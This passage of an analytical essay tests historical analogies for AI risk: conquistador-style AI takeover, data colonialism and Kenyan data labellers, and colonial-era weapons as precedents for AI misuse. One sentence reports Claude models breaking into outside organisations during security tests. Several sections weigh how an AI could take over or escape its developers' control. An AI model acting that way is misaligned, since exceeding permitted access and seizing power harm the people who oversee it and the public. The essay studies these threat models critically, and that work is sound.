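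Restall also disputes the idea that the conquest was over quickly. The Spanish initially ruled through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya fought beside the Spanish against the neighbouring K'iche', then rebelled against the Spanish twice. A participant in the discussion of the 2020 talk said the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

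Kokotajlo also answered this objection, in a later exchange about his reading. He argued that the decisive moment is when the losing side no longer has a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst harm comes a century later. For AI, this would put the deadline for action well before any catastrophe. Manco Inca's rebellion shows how hard such a moment is to identify. His forces destroyed whole columns of Spanish troops several years after the ambush in which Atahualpa was captured, so the Inca had not yet lost their chance at the time of the ambush, and nobody in Peru could have known when they would.

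### How small was the advantage?

The essay's argument depends on the Spanish having been only slightly better equipped, and not all historians agree that they were. In "Burying the White Gods" (reproduced on the website Hall of Maat), Camilla Townsend complains about scholars who avoid or deny the Europeans' superior technical ability to conquer. In the view she sets out, the technological advantage was large enough to ensure a Spanish victory, especially if technology means more than firearms. *Polygamy, Human Sacrifices, and Steel* (Lakeman, 2020), a review of Townsend's book on the Aztecs, puts Aztec development in the early 1500s close to that of the ancient Greeks, Persians, Chinese and Indians, which suggests a gap of many centuries. A critic of the essay quotes a military historian who put the gap in weapons at "thousands of years".

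The Spanish had steel, horses, cannons and ships, which their enemies lacked. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most important of these advantages in Mexico, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He suspected that ships should rank higher, since the small fleet the Spanish built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory. The invaders were still vulnerable. Their handguns took about two minutes to reload, according to Kokotajlo, and many soldiers gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* describes how the Mexica, the Aztecs of Tenochtitlan, trapped the Spanish in the city in 1520. The Mexica threw spears and barbed darts from fortified rooftops and could cut the causeways to the mainland by raising the drawbridges. Cortés had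 a portable bridge built for the escape, but the Mexica captured it.

Other historians go further and reject technology as the main explanation. Restall includes European superiority among his myths, and R. Alan Covey's history of the Inca conquest, which Dyck also reviews, describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Covey thinks explanations based on Spanish social and technological advantages carry over assumptions from nineteenth-century writers who believed in racial superiority. An explanation's history doesn't make it false, though, and the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Even with horses and steel, the Spanish could not have taken Tenochtitlan without the Tlaxcalans, but a few hundred Spaniards would have been much less useful to the Tlaxcalans without a military advantage.

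When pressed on the size of the gap, Kokotajlo conceded that Spanish technology was much better, judged by its results. He had meant that it did not look much better on paper, since both sides fielded mostly men on foot with shields and hand weapons. The conquests would then show that observers can badly underestimate an advantage before anyone has tested it in a fight. This is easier to defend than the claim that small advantages win, and it may be more useful, because people assessing an AI system's weapons or strategies will also judge them mostly on paper.

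Kokotajlo also thought that experience mattered. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and full training would have conquered Mexico, because they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands and had been dealing with unfamiliar peoples for decades. Pizarro had even questioned Cortés beforehand, according to the history Kokotajlo later read, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Kokotajlo acknowledged that no AI system would have experience of taking over the world. He suggested that greater intelligence might make up for this, but the conquests offer no evidence for that, since nobody supposes that Pizarro was more intelligent than Atahualpa.

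### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked convenient cases. He argued that three conquerors from one small region within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence. He also wrote that, knowing about Cortés and Pizarro, he had predicted there would be similar stories from the same period, then searched and found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. The successful prediction is some evidence for his argument, but he was looking for another success, so his search would not have turned up failed attempts at conquest.

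Many attempts at conquest failed. Juan Ponce de León died after fighting with local people while trying to found a colony in Florida. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela only from 1528 to 1556. Pedro de Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. According to W. George Lovell's book, which Dyck reviews, many of the Indigenous people Alvarado had forced to come with him died crossing the snowbound Andes. On the far side he found that another Spaniard, Diego de Almagro, had already founded a city at Quito. When someone asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Under Laplace's rule, adding a dozen failures to three successes would cut the chance of another success from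 80% to about 24%.

But an expedition that starved before it found an empire is poor evidence about what happens when a small force attacks one. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Aztec and Inca empires both fell at the first attempt. In a way, Alvarado's failure supports him, because the Inca empire had gone to a rival Spaniard. Alvarado lost if we count attempts by conquistador, but the Incas lost their empire anyway, and it made little difference to them which Spaniard won. People threatened by many AI systems would be in a similar position, since the failure of most of the systems would not help them if one succeeded.

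Counting by target also includes the states that did not fall, most of them in Asia. The Portuguese took ports and some disputed territory on the edges of India, but they conquered neither China nor Japan. J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* argues more broadly that Europeans of this period had no general military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa. But Albuquerque never tried to conquer a large Asian state, and Malacca, which he did capture, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than he had. His campaign is good evidence that a small force can seize valuable positions from stronger neighbours, but weaker evidence that it can rule those neighbours. It is also the only one of the three cases that did not involve epidemic disease.

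The conquests therefore show that a small force can take over a much larger society when that society is divided, the newcomers have something that local factions want, and the defenders have never met anything like them. Three victories can't show how often a small force succeeds without those conditions.

### A conqueror that people build

Unlike any AI system, Cortés was a person, was born with human drives and came from elsewhere. Any one of these differences could make the analogy invalid.

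The difference in goals has drawn the sharpest criticism. One critic of the colonial comparison argues that competition for land and resources drove the conquests, whereas AI doesn't need food or territory and produces nothing until someone gives it an instruction. The critic would compare AI with antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which never set out to attack anyone and which people bred by using a powerful tool carelessly. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, doesn't believe AI needs a conqueror's motives to be dangerous. In an April interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that a superintelligence would not have to hate people or want what they have. It might cool the planet to make its computers run more efficiently, with no built-in concern for anyone who froze.

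Yampolskiy's example assumes that the system has goals of its own, which is the point in dispute. But the critic's description of AI as a machine that waits for instructions is out of date. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations during security tests did something serious that their makers didn't want, without any desire for land. Their behaviour still falls far short of a plan to rule, which Cortés had before he left the coast.

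Where the conqueror comes from matters more for deciding what to do. AI developers can inspect and train their systems and test them in simulations before release, which the Aztecs could not do with Cortés. Developers can also restrict their systems' access and switch them off. But an AI system starts inside the society it might threaten, already trained on that society's languages and history, while Cortés depended on interpreters such as Malintzin, an enslaved teenager. The third lesson, about conquerors who know very little, therefore hardly applies to AI systems like that. They would need less luck than Cortés did, but their developers have much more opportunity to stop them early.

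Cortés's relationship with his own superiors in the Spanish colonies is a closer match for AI. He was supposed to answer to them, but he exceeded his authority, and when they sent soldiers to stop him, he defeated the soldiers and recruited them. His superiors had lost control of him in almost the sense that applies to AI. Yet he went on to claim Mexico for the Spanish crown, and the crown kept it, because he still wanted things that only the crown could give him, such as legal recognition. We can't infer from this case whether an AI system would continue to need anything from people.

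The conquistadors were also human. They got tired, quarrelled and died, and they could not copy themselves. Kokotajlo thinks this strengthens the argument, because if people with an ordinary human range of cunning could do so much, a system with a larger advantage should find it easier. But being human also helped the Spanish, who could eat local food, marry into noble families and settle on the land. AI systems depend on chips, power stations and data centres that people build and maintain. Until machines can do that work, an AI system that turned on its human allies would be attacking the people who keep it running.

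### Guns, sticks and squirrels

Some later writers have used the conquests for a different purpose. Yampolskiy has compared the meeting of AI and humanity to what the critic who prefers the bacteria comparison calls "guns against sticks". He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that societies can restrain individuals because all humans have roughly the same power and intelligence, and that superintelligence would open "a huge gap". He usually compares humanity to squirrels, which can't imagine guns or traps and so could never predict how people would kill them.

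Yampolskiy's argument is nearly the opposite of the one from Cortés. The 2020 essay was written to show that takeover does not require an enormous gap, whereas his case depends on one. If he is right about the gap, he doesn't need the example of the conquistadors, who were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. The example is even a little awkward for him, because the rough equality that is supposed to keep humans safe from one another did not save the Aztecs from the Spanish. "Guns against sticks" illustrates a mismatch but gives no reason to expect one.

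Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also invoke the Aztecs in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default if anyone builds it. A conquest can help readers imagine facing an opponent whose abilities they don't understand, but it can't show that people would lose control by default. That would require evidence about how AI systems develop and how well people can control them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) describes the book as the closest thing there is to a canonical case for AI doom, and observes that the book's title would lead anyone to expect plenty of evidence. Barnett had raised the problem of disease five years earlier.

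Someone uses the conquests more modestly in the discussion of *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post on how AI might take power from people. They cite the 2020 essay to support the remark that the conquistadors "didn't do anything magical" to defeat the Aztecs. The history can support this argument, which makes no forecast and only answers people who dismiss takeover because they assume it would need miraculous technology.

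### People with AI advisers

Kokotajlo thought the conquests pointed to a conflict between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers and one without, rather than between humans and robots. The group with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, and obedient humans put down the rebellions of the rest. He said in the talk that an AI takeover would probably be mostly non-military. When asked for a modern equivalent of Spanish armour, however, he proposed a rifle that a person would carry and aim, but that would fire only when its computer calculated that the bullet would hit.

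For most of this story, people are deliberately using AI to gain power over others, which is misuse. It becomes loss of control only if the AI advisers stop serving the group that relied on them, as Cortés stopped serving the Tlaxcalans' purposes once Tenochtitlan had fallen. The Tlaxcalans' mistake, if it was one, was to bring in a powerful outsider against an enemy they already hated. A government or company that hands its strategy to AI systems to beat a rival would be taking the same kind of risk, and the rival would be in danger whether or not the systems kept serving the group that used them. Preventing any faction from seizing power with AI would protect people from this misuse and remove the most obvious route to loss of control.

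## Does colonial history argue for putting present harms first?

Other writers cast companies and governments as the colonisers and AI as one of their tools. They focus less on the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru than on its aftermath, when the Spanish took silver, land and labour from people with little power to refuse. They see a similar relationship today between technology companies and the people who supply them with data and cheap labour, and they want it to change now.

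### Four versions of the comparison

The most ambitious version comes from Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*. They argue that data colonialism is literally a new stage of colonialism, on a par with the original seizure of land. Colonial resources and plantation labour helped industrial capitalism grow, so they expect today's mass collection of data to lay the foundations for a new kind of capitalism. Both stages involve appropriation. Colonisers treated inhabited land as if nobody owned it, and companies treat the record of people's lives as free to take. People lose freedom as well as money, because whoever holds the data can use it to govern how they live. On this theory, data colonialism can happen to anyone, in Ohio as much as in Kenya, though its effects are worst where the damage from the older colonialism persists.

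*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applies the idea of *coloniality*, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, to particular practices in AI. One is unequal exchange, as when companies pay people in former colonies very little to label the data that AI systems learn from. Another is experimenting on people with weak legal protection. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection laws there were weaker than in Britain. Mohamed and his co-authors think developers could use this history as a form of foresight. British colonies once served as laboratories for new medical practices, so it makes sense to ask early where a company will test a risky product.

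In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) focuses more on how companies justify themselves. Facebook announced in 2016 that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images, and presented the project as humanitarian aid and a way of "connecting the unconnected". To Birhane, this sounds like the colonial civilising mission, in which outsiders assume they know what Africans need and expect gratitude for supplying it. She emphasises the harm of dependence, citing an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which leaves local programmers to write add-ons for other people's products.

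Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a 2025 history of OpenAI, combines all of these features. In Hendrix's interview *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), Hao describes each leading AI company as an empire that takes labour and resources while claiming to be morally better than its rivals, as the British claimed to be better than the Dutch. In her account, the companies have a modern civilising mission, promising heaven if the right company builds advanced AI first and threatening hell if the wrong one does. In a later interview for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she says that fear of AI going rogue helps companies justify their control of the technology. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the fear is mistaken, since a company can have a selfish reason for giving an accurate warning.

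### The workers who made ChatGPT less toxic

Hao's argument depends heavily on reporting about the people who do the industry's least pleasant work. The best-documented case began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. About three dozen workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. Sama disputed several of its findings.

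| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| **Take-home pay per hour** | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| **Passages per nine-hour shift** | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| **Counselling** | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this rate also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors. The most junior workers, who were the majority, earned no more than $1.44 an hour after tax, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Mophat Okinyi, whom Hao interviewed, changed so much while doing the work that his wife left him and took his stepdaughter with her.

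Sama ended the contracts eight months early. A separate project for OpenAI had come to include collecting illegal images, which OpenAI blamed on a miscommunication. Managers told the labellers that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them told Perrigo. Most moved to lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs.

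Sama then gave up content moderation but kept labelling AI data for Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta ended a large contract in April 2026, and Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported the redundancies that followed. By November Sama was selling off its assets and blaming lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Former Facebook moderators have been suing Meta and Sama since 2022 over low pay and poor mental health support, as the American broadcaster WHIO reported. Thirty of them are claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes how other workers have organised through Kenya's Data Labelers Association to campaign against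 pay that is still low.

The colonial comparison fits much of this. The work went to a former colony because labour was cheap there, and most of the benefit went to a company and its users on another continent. The comparison fits the ending less well, because Sama's workers objected to losing the contract, whereas colonial subjects rarely objected when the colonisers left. The workers seem to have wanted the same customer with better pay and proper care, which a boycott of AI labelling in Kenya would not have given them.

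Present harm and AI safety are also hard to treat as rival causes here, because the workers were doing safety work. OpenAI protected ChatGPT's users from abusive text by having people in Nairobi read it.

### Colonialism without conquest

Colonial rule involved conquest, killing and laws that gave the colonised fewer rights, none of which happens when someone accepts an app's terms of service. The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord therefore reject the label "data colonialism" and prefer "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers always used a variety of methods, and that law and record-keeping replaced some of the violence as colonial rule developed. In their view, colonialism is defined by the claim of a few people to the world's resources. They accept that physical violence plays a smaller part today, that data colonialism has two main centres, China and the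 West, and that it may disrupt people's ways of life less visibly.

This reply defends the use of the word "colonial" but weakens any argument about priorities that relies on the word. People regard colonialism as one of history's great crimes largely because of the massacres, slavery and legal subjection. If colonialism can occur without them, calling something colonial no longer shows that it is comparably grave.

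Some of today's technology may well have contributed to killing, though not mainly through extraction. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts the death of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia. In November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him. His son and others are suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. If the court agrees, this will be a much graver harm than underpaid labelling. But the complaint is about what Meta's systems spread in Ethiopia, which a theory about what companies take from poor countries doesn't explain very well.

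Other critics worry that the word "colonialism" hides differences between countries. Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré warn against "data universalism", the assumption that data collection works the same way everywhere. Segura and Waisbord point out that Latin America's digital infrastructure is less developed, so data collection can't spread there as it did in Europe. Couldry and Mejias answer that American companies are now paving the way for that infrastructure. They also think that opposing a global business requires a general theory, even though resistance has to be local. Mohamed and colleagues are more cautious, warning that their own framework can reduce real lives to crude oppositions such as "West and the rest".

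The sociologist Antonio Casilli objects that loose talk of colonialism portrays formerly colonised countries as victims who never act for themselves. These countries do often choose AI and gain from it. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that data labelling brings economic development and flexible work. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect taken Meta's side. Hao answers that countries without capital offer their data, minerals and labour because colonial rule left them with little else to bargain with. This fairly describes a weak negotiating position, but a poor country still makes its own decisions. A government's choices are also distinct from those of its citizens, and the Kenyans who label data do not necessarily benefit from the terms their government accepts.

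Birhane avoids most of this difficulty because she rejects a business model, not AI itself. She praises a Kenyan team's program for detecting disease in cassava plants. Hao likewise admires Te Hiku Media, a Māori-language radio station in New Zealand, which built its own speech recognition tool to transcribe decades of recordings and refuses to hand the data to large technology companies. Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run the station, call data "the last frontier of colonization" and evidently see no contradiction in using the technology.

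### From resemblance to priority

Couldry and Mejias come closest to claiming outright that this problem should come first. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, they set out to give substance to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's call for a fight against "dataism", roughly the faith that enough data can explain and run the world. Harari called this fight "the most urgent political and economic project" of the century, which would put it ahead of preventing wars, preventing pandemics and AI safety. A resemblance to colonialism can't support such a ranking, because it identifies a kind of injustice without measuring how serious the injustice is.

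A mistake in *Empire of AI* illustrates the gap. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. WIRED (2025) reported that Andy Masley had alerted her to the error. Masley runs a Washington organisation that is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by comparing the size of problems. Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that labelled cubic metres as litres. By the document's figures, each of the 88,000 residents used less than a glass of water a day.

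By Hao's corrected figures, the residents used about 5.1 billion litres in 2019 and the data centre could use 5.3 billion litres a year, or 1.045 times as much. Masley puts the ratio at about 0.22 in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. Hao's figure for the data centre is the most that Google would be permitted to draw, and she argues that any discount would be a guess. She adds that operators can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48% more water for three existing data centres.

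This correction barely affects the colonial comparison. A rich foreign company still wanted to draw heavily on a public water source during a drought, and local activists still had to fight for years to get its attention. Hao could call this extraction as reasonably at a ratio of 0.22 as at 1,000. But anyone deciding whether the water of Cerrillos matters more than some other problem would have to start again, because the estimate has shrunk by a factor of between 1,000 and 4,500. If a description still fits after the harm changes that much, we can't use it to rank the harm against others.

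There are better reasons than colonial history to deal with present harms first. One is certainty, since the Sama workers definitely suffered and nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. Another is cost. OpenAI put the value of its dealings with Sama at about $150,000, which buys 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Doubling a take-home wage of $1.50 an hour for all those hours would have cost about $18,000 before tax. In January 2023 the company was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. Better pay wouldn't have stopped the visions, but shorter shifts and reliable counselling might have helped, and neither would have been expensive by OpenAI's standards.

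OpenAI also had a duty to the workers because it was the customer for their work. It would have had this duty however large the other dangers were. The duty is a reason for OpenAI to act, but a government or charity that had no part in the arrangement can't use it to decide how to divide its budget between data workers and the prevention of future disasters.

Mohamed and colleagues make a more careful claim about priorities. They criticise the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017, for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI. They call both issues critical, but object that the guidelines did not address who would be hurt first, namely people in the conflict zones of poorer countries, or whose values the principles represented. Someone could accept all of this and still put future capability risk first, provided they paid attention to who bears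 the risk and who gets a say in reducing it.

### Worlds that have already ended

Some Indigenous scholars question the assumption that catastrophe is still to come. Writing about climate change, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte has argued that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. American colonialism had already brought his people the things others fear from a hotter future, such as forced relocation, ruined ecosystems and the collapse of a way of life. Lawrence Gross, an Anishinaabe scholar of religion, writes that the Anishinaabe have seen the end of their world, and calls the lasting damage "postapocalypse stress syndrome".

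Applied to AI, the argument challenges how people talk about extinction. Those who warn that "humanity" faces its first existential threat treat humanity as a single group that has been safe until now. They leave out the peoples who have already lost most of their population, their government and sometimes their language. The argument also raises the question of whose world the warning is meant to save. Someone whose community is still recovering from one catastrophe could reasonably resent being told to put that aside for a hypothetical one, especially by people whose countries grew rich from the first.

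Still, people who survive the end of their world can rebuild and demand justice, which nobody could do after human extinction, and this difference matters for priorities. The Nahua, who included the Aztecs, lost an empire and most of their population, yet more than a million people speak Nahuatl today. Te Hiku Media is part of a revival of the Māori language after colonial policies had almost destroyed it. Past catastrophes also don't make a future one less likely or less bad.

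If anything, colonial history makes some warnings about AI easier to believe. The closest parallel to colonialism is an AI takeover that leaves people alive but powerless, which gets less attention in public debate than extinction. The descendants of colonised peoples know more than most about what that is like. This is a good reason to involve them in decisions about future AI, as well as to repair what colonialism did to them.

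### Who will control future systems?

Hao uses the history of the British East India Company to connect present extraction with future dangers from AI. The company began as a trading business. Trade gave it economic and then political leverage in India, until it could do as it liked and ended up ruling the subcontinent. Eventually the British state took over. Hao told Hendrix that she sees the same thing happening now, as AI companies and the US government each use the other to extend their power. If she is right, the people who control extraction today will also control the far more capable systems of the future, and restraining them now would reduce both the present harms and the future dangers.

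This is the most promising argument in the colonial literature for acting early. People who worry about future AI have reason to take it seriously, because a takeover by a single company or government is one of the outcomes they fear.

Hao's summary simplifies the history. The East India Company became a ruler through force as well as trade. It had its own army and won control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757. The Levant Company, another English company, traded in the Ottoman Empire for more than two centuries without ruling any of it, probably partly because the Ottoman state remained strong while the Mughal empire in India was breaking up. On that reading, whether AI companies come to dominate a country depends as much on the strength of its government as on how much data they collect.

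Hao's reply also changes which present harms look urgent. If extraction matters because it leads to future power, the harms to tackle first are those that add most to a company's power, which may not be the ones that hurt people most. Kenya could guarantee its data labellers a decent wage without slowing OpenAI down. Limits on mergers, or on how much computing capacity one company can own, would do more to restrain future power but wouldn't help the labellers.

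The argument also doesn't cover loss of control. The East India Company's directors knew their company was ruling Bengal, and they profited from it. An AI developer could lose control of a system without having sought power over anyone. Splitting the industry into smaller companies might make this more likely if they competed by cutting corners on safety.

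## What do machine guns, poison gas and the 1991 Gulf War say about people misusing AI?

By the 1890s, colonial armies had Hiram Maxim's machine gun, which could fire about 600 rounds a minute. The colonial wars fought with it are an obvious precedent for the misuse of AI, as are the poison gas of the First World War and the guided weapons of the 1991 Gulf War. In each case people used a new technology against other people, and the technology had no aims of its own.

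### Omdurman and Adwa

On 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener's British and Egyptian army fought the forces of the Mahdist state, which then ruled most of Sudan, outside Omdurman. The Mahdists had thousands of captured rifles, but many were old, and most of the men carried swords or spears. They charged in daylight across open ground towards artillery, gunboats, modern rifles and Maxim guns. About 12,000 of them died, compared with 47 or 48 on Kitchener's side. Nearly half of Kitchener's dead fell when a British cavalry regiment used lances to charge concealed infantry, giving up its advantage in firepower. That year the writer Hilaire Belloc mocked the imperial attitude in the couplet "Whatever happens, we have got / The Maxim gun, and they have not."

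Two years earlier, Ethiopia had defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Italy invaded again in the 1930s, and won.

| | Adwa, 1896 | Omdurman, 1898 | Amba Aradam, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invaders** | Italy, about 14,500–17,800 | Britain and Egypt, 25,800 | Italy, 70,000 |
| **Defenders** | Ethiopia, 73,000–100,000 | Mahdist state, 35,000–50,000 | Ethiopia, 80,000 |
| **Invaders' losses** | About 6,000 killed | 47 or 48 killed | 800 killed or wounded |
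| **Defenders' losses** | About 3,900–7,000 killed | About 12,000 killed | About 6,000 killed |
| **Winner** | Ethiopia | Britain and Egypt | Italy |

Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians. These weapons helped him win, but he also had at least four times as many soldiers as the Italians, whose columns lost touch with one another in the mountains overnight. But the Mahdists also outnumbered their enemy, which did them little good because most of them never got close enough to fight.

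Adwa came first, so we can't explain the difference by saying that modern weapons hadn't yet reached Africa. How fast the advantage spread depended heavily on who was willing to sell to whom. Menelik had trade routes to the coast and competing foreign suppliers, while the Mahdists were largely cut off. In 1890 the European powers also agreed in Brussels to restrict sales of modern firearms across much of the continent, officially as part of their campaign against the slave trade.

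Ethiopia then fell behind again. At Amba Aradam the Italians had 5,000 machine guns to the Ethiopians' 400, and 170 aircraft. Menelik had been able to buy rifles, but his successors could not buy an industry like the one that supplied Italy with aircraft and shells. Among the industrial powers, the machine gun soon stopped giving any side an advantage. In 1916, 18 years after Omdurman, about 19,000 British soldiers died on the first day of the Somme, many of them walking towards German machine guns.

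People who write about AI have made little of this history, and they usually mention machine guns to make a point about inventors. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, tells the story of Richard Gatling in *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons. Gatling hoped that a gun that let one man do the work of a hundred would shrink armies and so save lives. He did not learn from the result. Ding and Dafoe recount in *Engines of Power* (2021) that he later imagined an electrical machine that would bring peace by killing whole armies at the flip of a switch. His example is a good reason to distrust developers' predictions about how others will use their products, but it has nothing to do with unequal access, which is the reason to compare Omdurman and Adwa.

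An AI system is in one way much easier to spread than a Maxim gun, because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can copy them. Running the copies still takes chips and electricity, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for some of the same reasons that the European powers restricted sales of rifles. Wider access to AI would help weak states resist strong ones, as access to rifles helped Ethiopia at Adwa, but it would also help criminals. Menelik's rifles went to an army under his command, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone who can afford to run the model, including people who want to commit fraud or make a pathogen. Adwa is therefore a fair argument against letting one government or company monopolise AI, but a poor one for giving it to everybody.

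### Poison gas

Before the First World War, the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, a process farmers still depend on for fertiliser. When the war began, he offered his skills to the army. On 22 April 1915, under his direction, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The troops there fled and left a gap several kilometres wide, but the German commanders had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

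The advantage lasted five months. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos in September, and both sides then developed more harmful gases and better masks. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the war, about 1% of the military dead, and injured far more.

Germany had already promised, in a declaration of 1899, not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. The gas at Ypres was released from cylinders, not projectiles, so German officials could argue that the attack was legal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poisonous gases and germ weapons in war, whatever the method. It still allowed states to make and stockpile them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A treaty that also banned the production and possession of chemical weapons did not take effect until 1997.

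The protocol had a mixed record. Britain and Germany held large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War and never used them against each other, partly because each expected the other to retaliate. Italy had ratified the protocol too, but in 1935 and 1936 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopians, who had no gas of their own. The protocol held best between countries that could hurt each other, and it didn't protect Ethiopia, which, like the Mahdists at Omdurman, couldn't hit back.

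### A ban before the weapon is common

The comparison between gas and AI has had prominent supporters. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the call for a pause in AI training, published an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Such weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The signatories, who included Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and thousands of AI researchers, expected them within years rather than decades. They warned that the weapons would need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and that terrorists and dictators would soon be able to buy them. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against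 them.

This is a fair description of chemists after the treaties, but many of Haber's colleagues behaved differently during the war. His gas unit included James Franck, Otto Hahn and Gustav Hertz, all future Nobel laureates. Scientists' reluctance to build weapons apparently depends a good deal on whether their country is at war and what its enemies are doing. The same may be true of AI researchers. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying post, which stressed global competition for leadership in AI.

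Governments have moved slowly. In Geneva in November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported, but they did not commit to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

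Even after fourteen years, though, the talks are early compared with the ban on gas, because autonomous weapons aren't yet common. The Geneva Protocol came a decade after Ypres, when over a million soldiers already knew what gas did. Activists say drones that can strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts, but ABC News notes that armies haven't deployed them widely. Diplomats therefore have a chance to set rules before armies come to depend on the weapons, but they are under less pressure to do so because no attack like the one at Ypres has shocked the public.

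The talks also take place under a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. The Geneva Protocol, by contrast, took effect among the countries that ratified it, even though the United States signed it and did not ratify it until 1975. Supporters of a ban could likewise write a treaty without the major military powers, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would initially bind only countries that were unlikely to break it, though it might make the weapons less respectable elsewhere.

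The most serious mismatch is that a violation can be harder to detect with drones than with gas. Soldiers and doctors can usually tell when someone has used gas, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or a program picked the target, and a software update can turn one kind of drone into the other. A government could therefore plausibly deny breaking the rule and would find it hard to prove that it had kept it. Mutual fear restrained the use of gas partly because each side would have known if the other had started.

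### A hundred hours in the desert

Gas and machine guns soon reached both sides in Europe. People who expect AI to bring a lasting military advantage prefer a more recent example, the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and early the next year a US-led coalition drove it out with six weeks of bombing and a ground war of about 100 hours. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the war as an illustration in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024).

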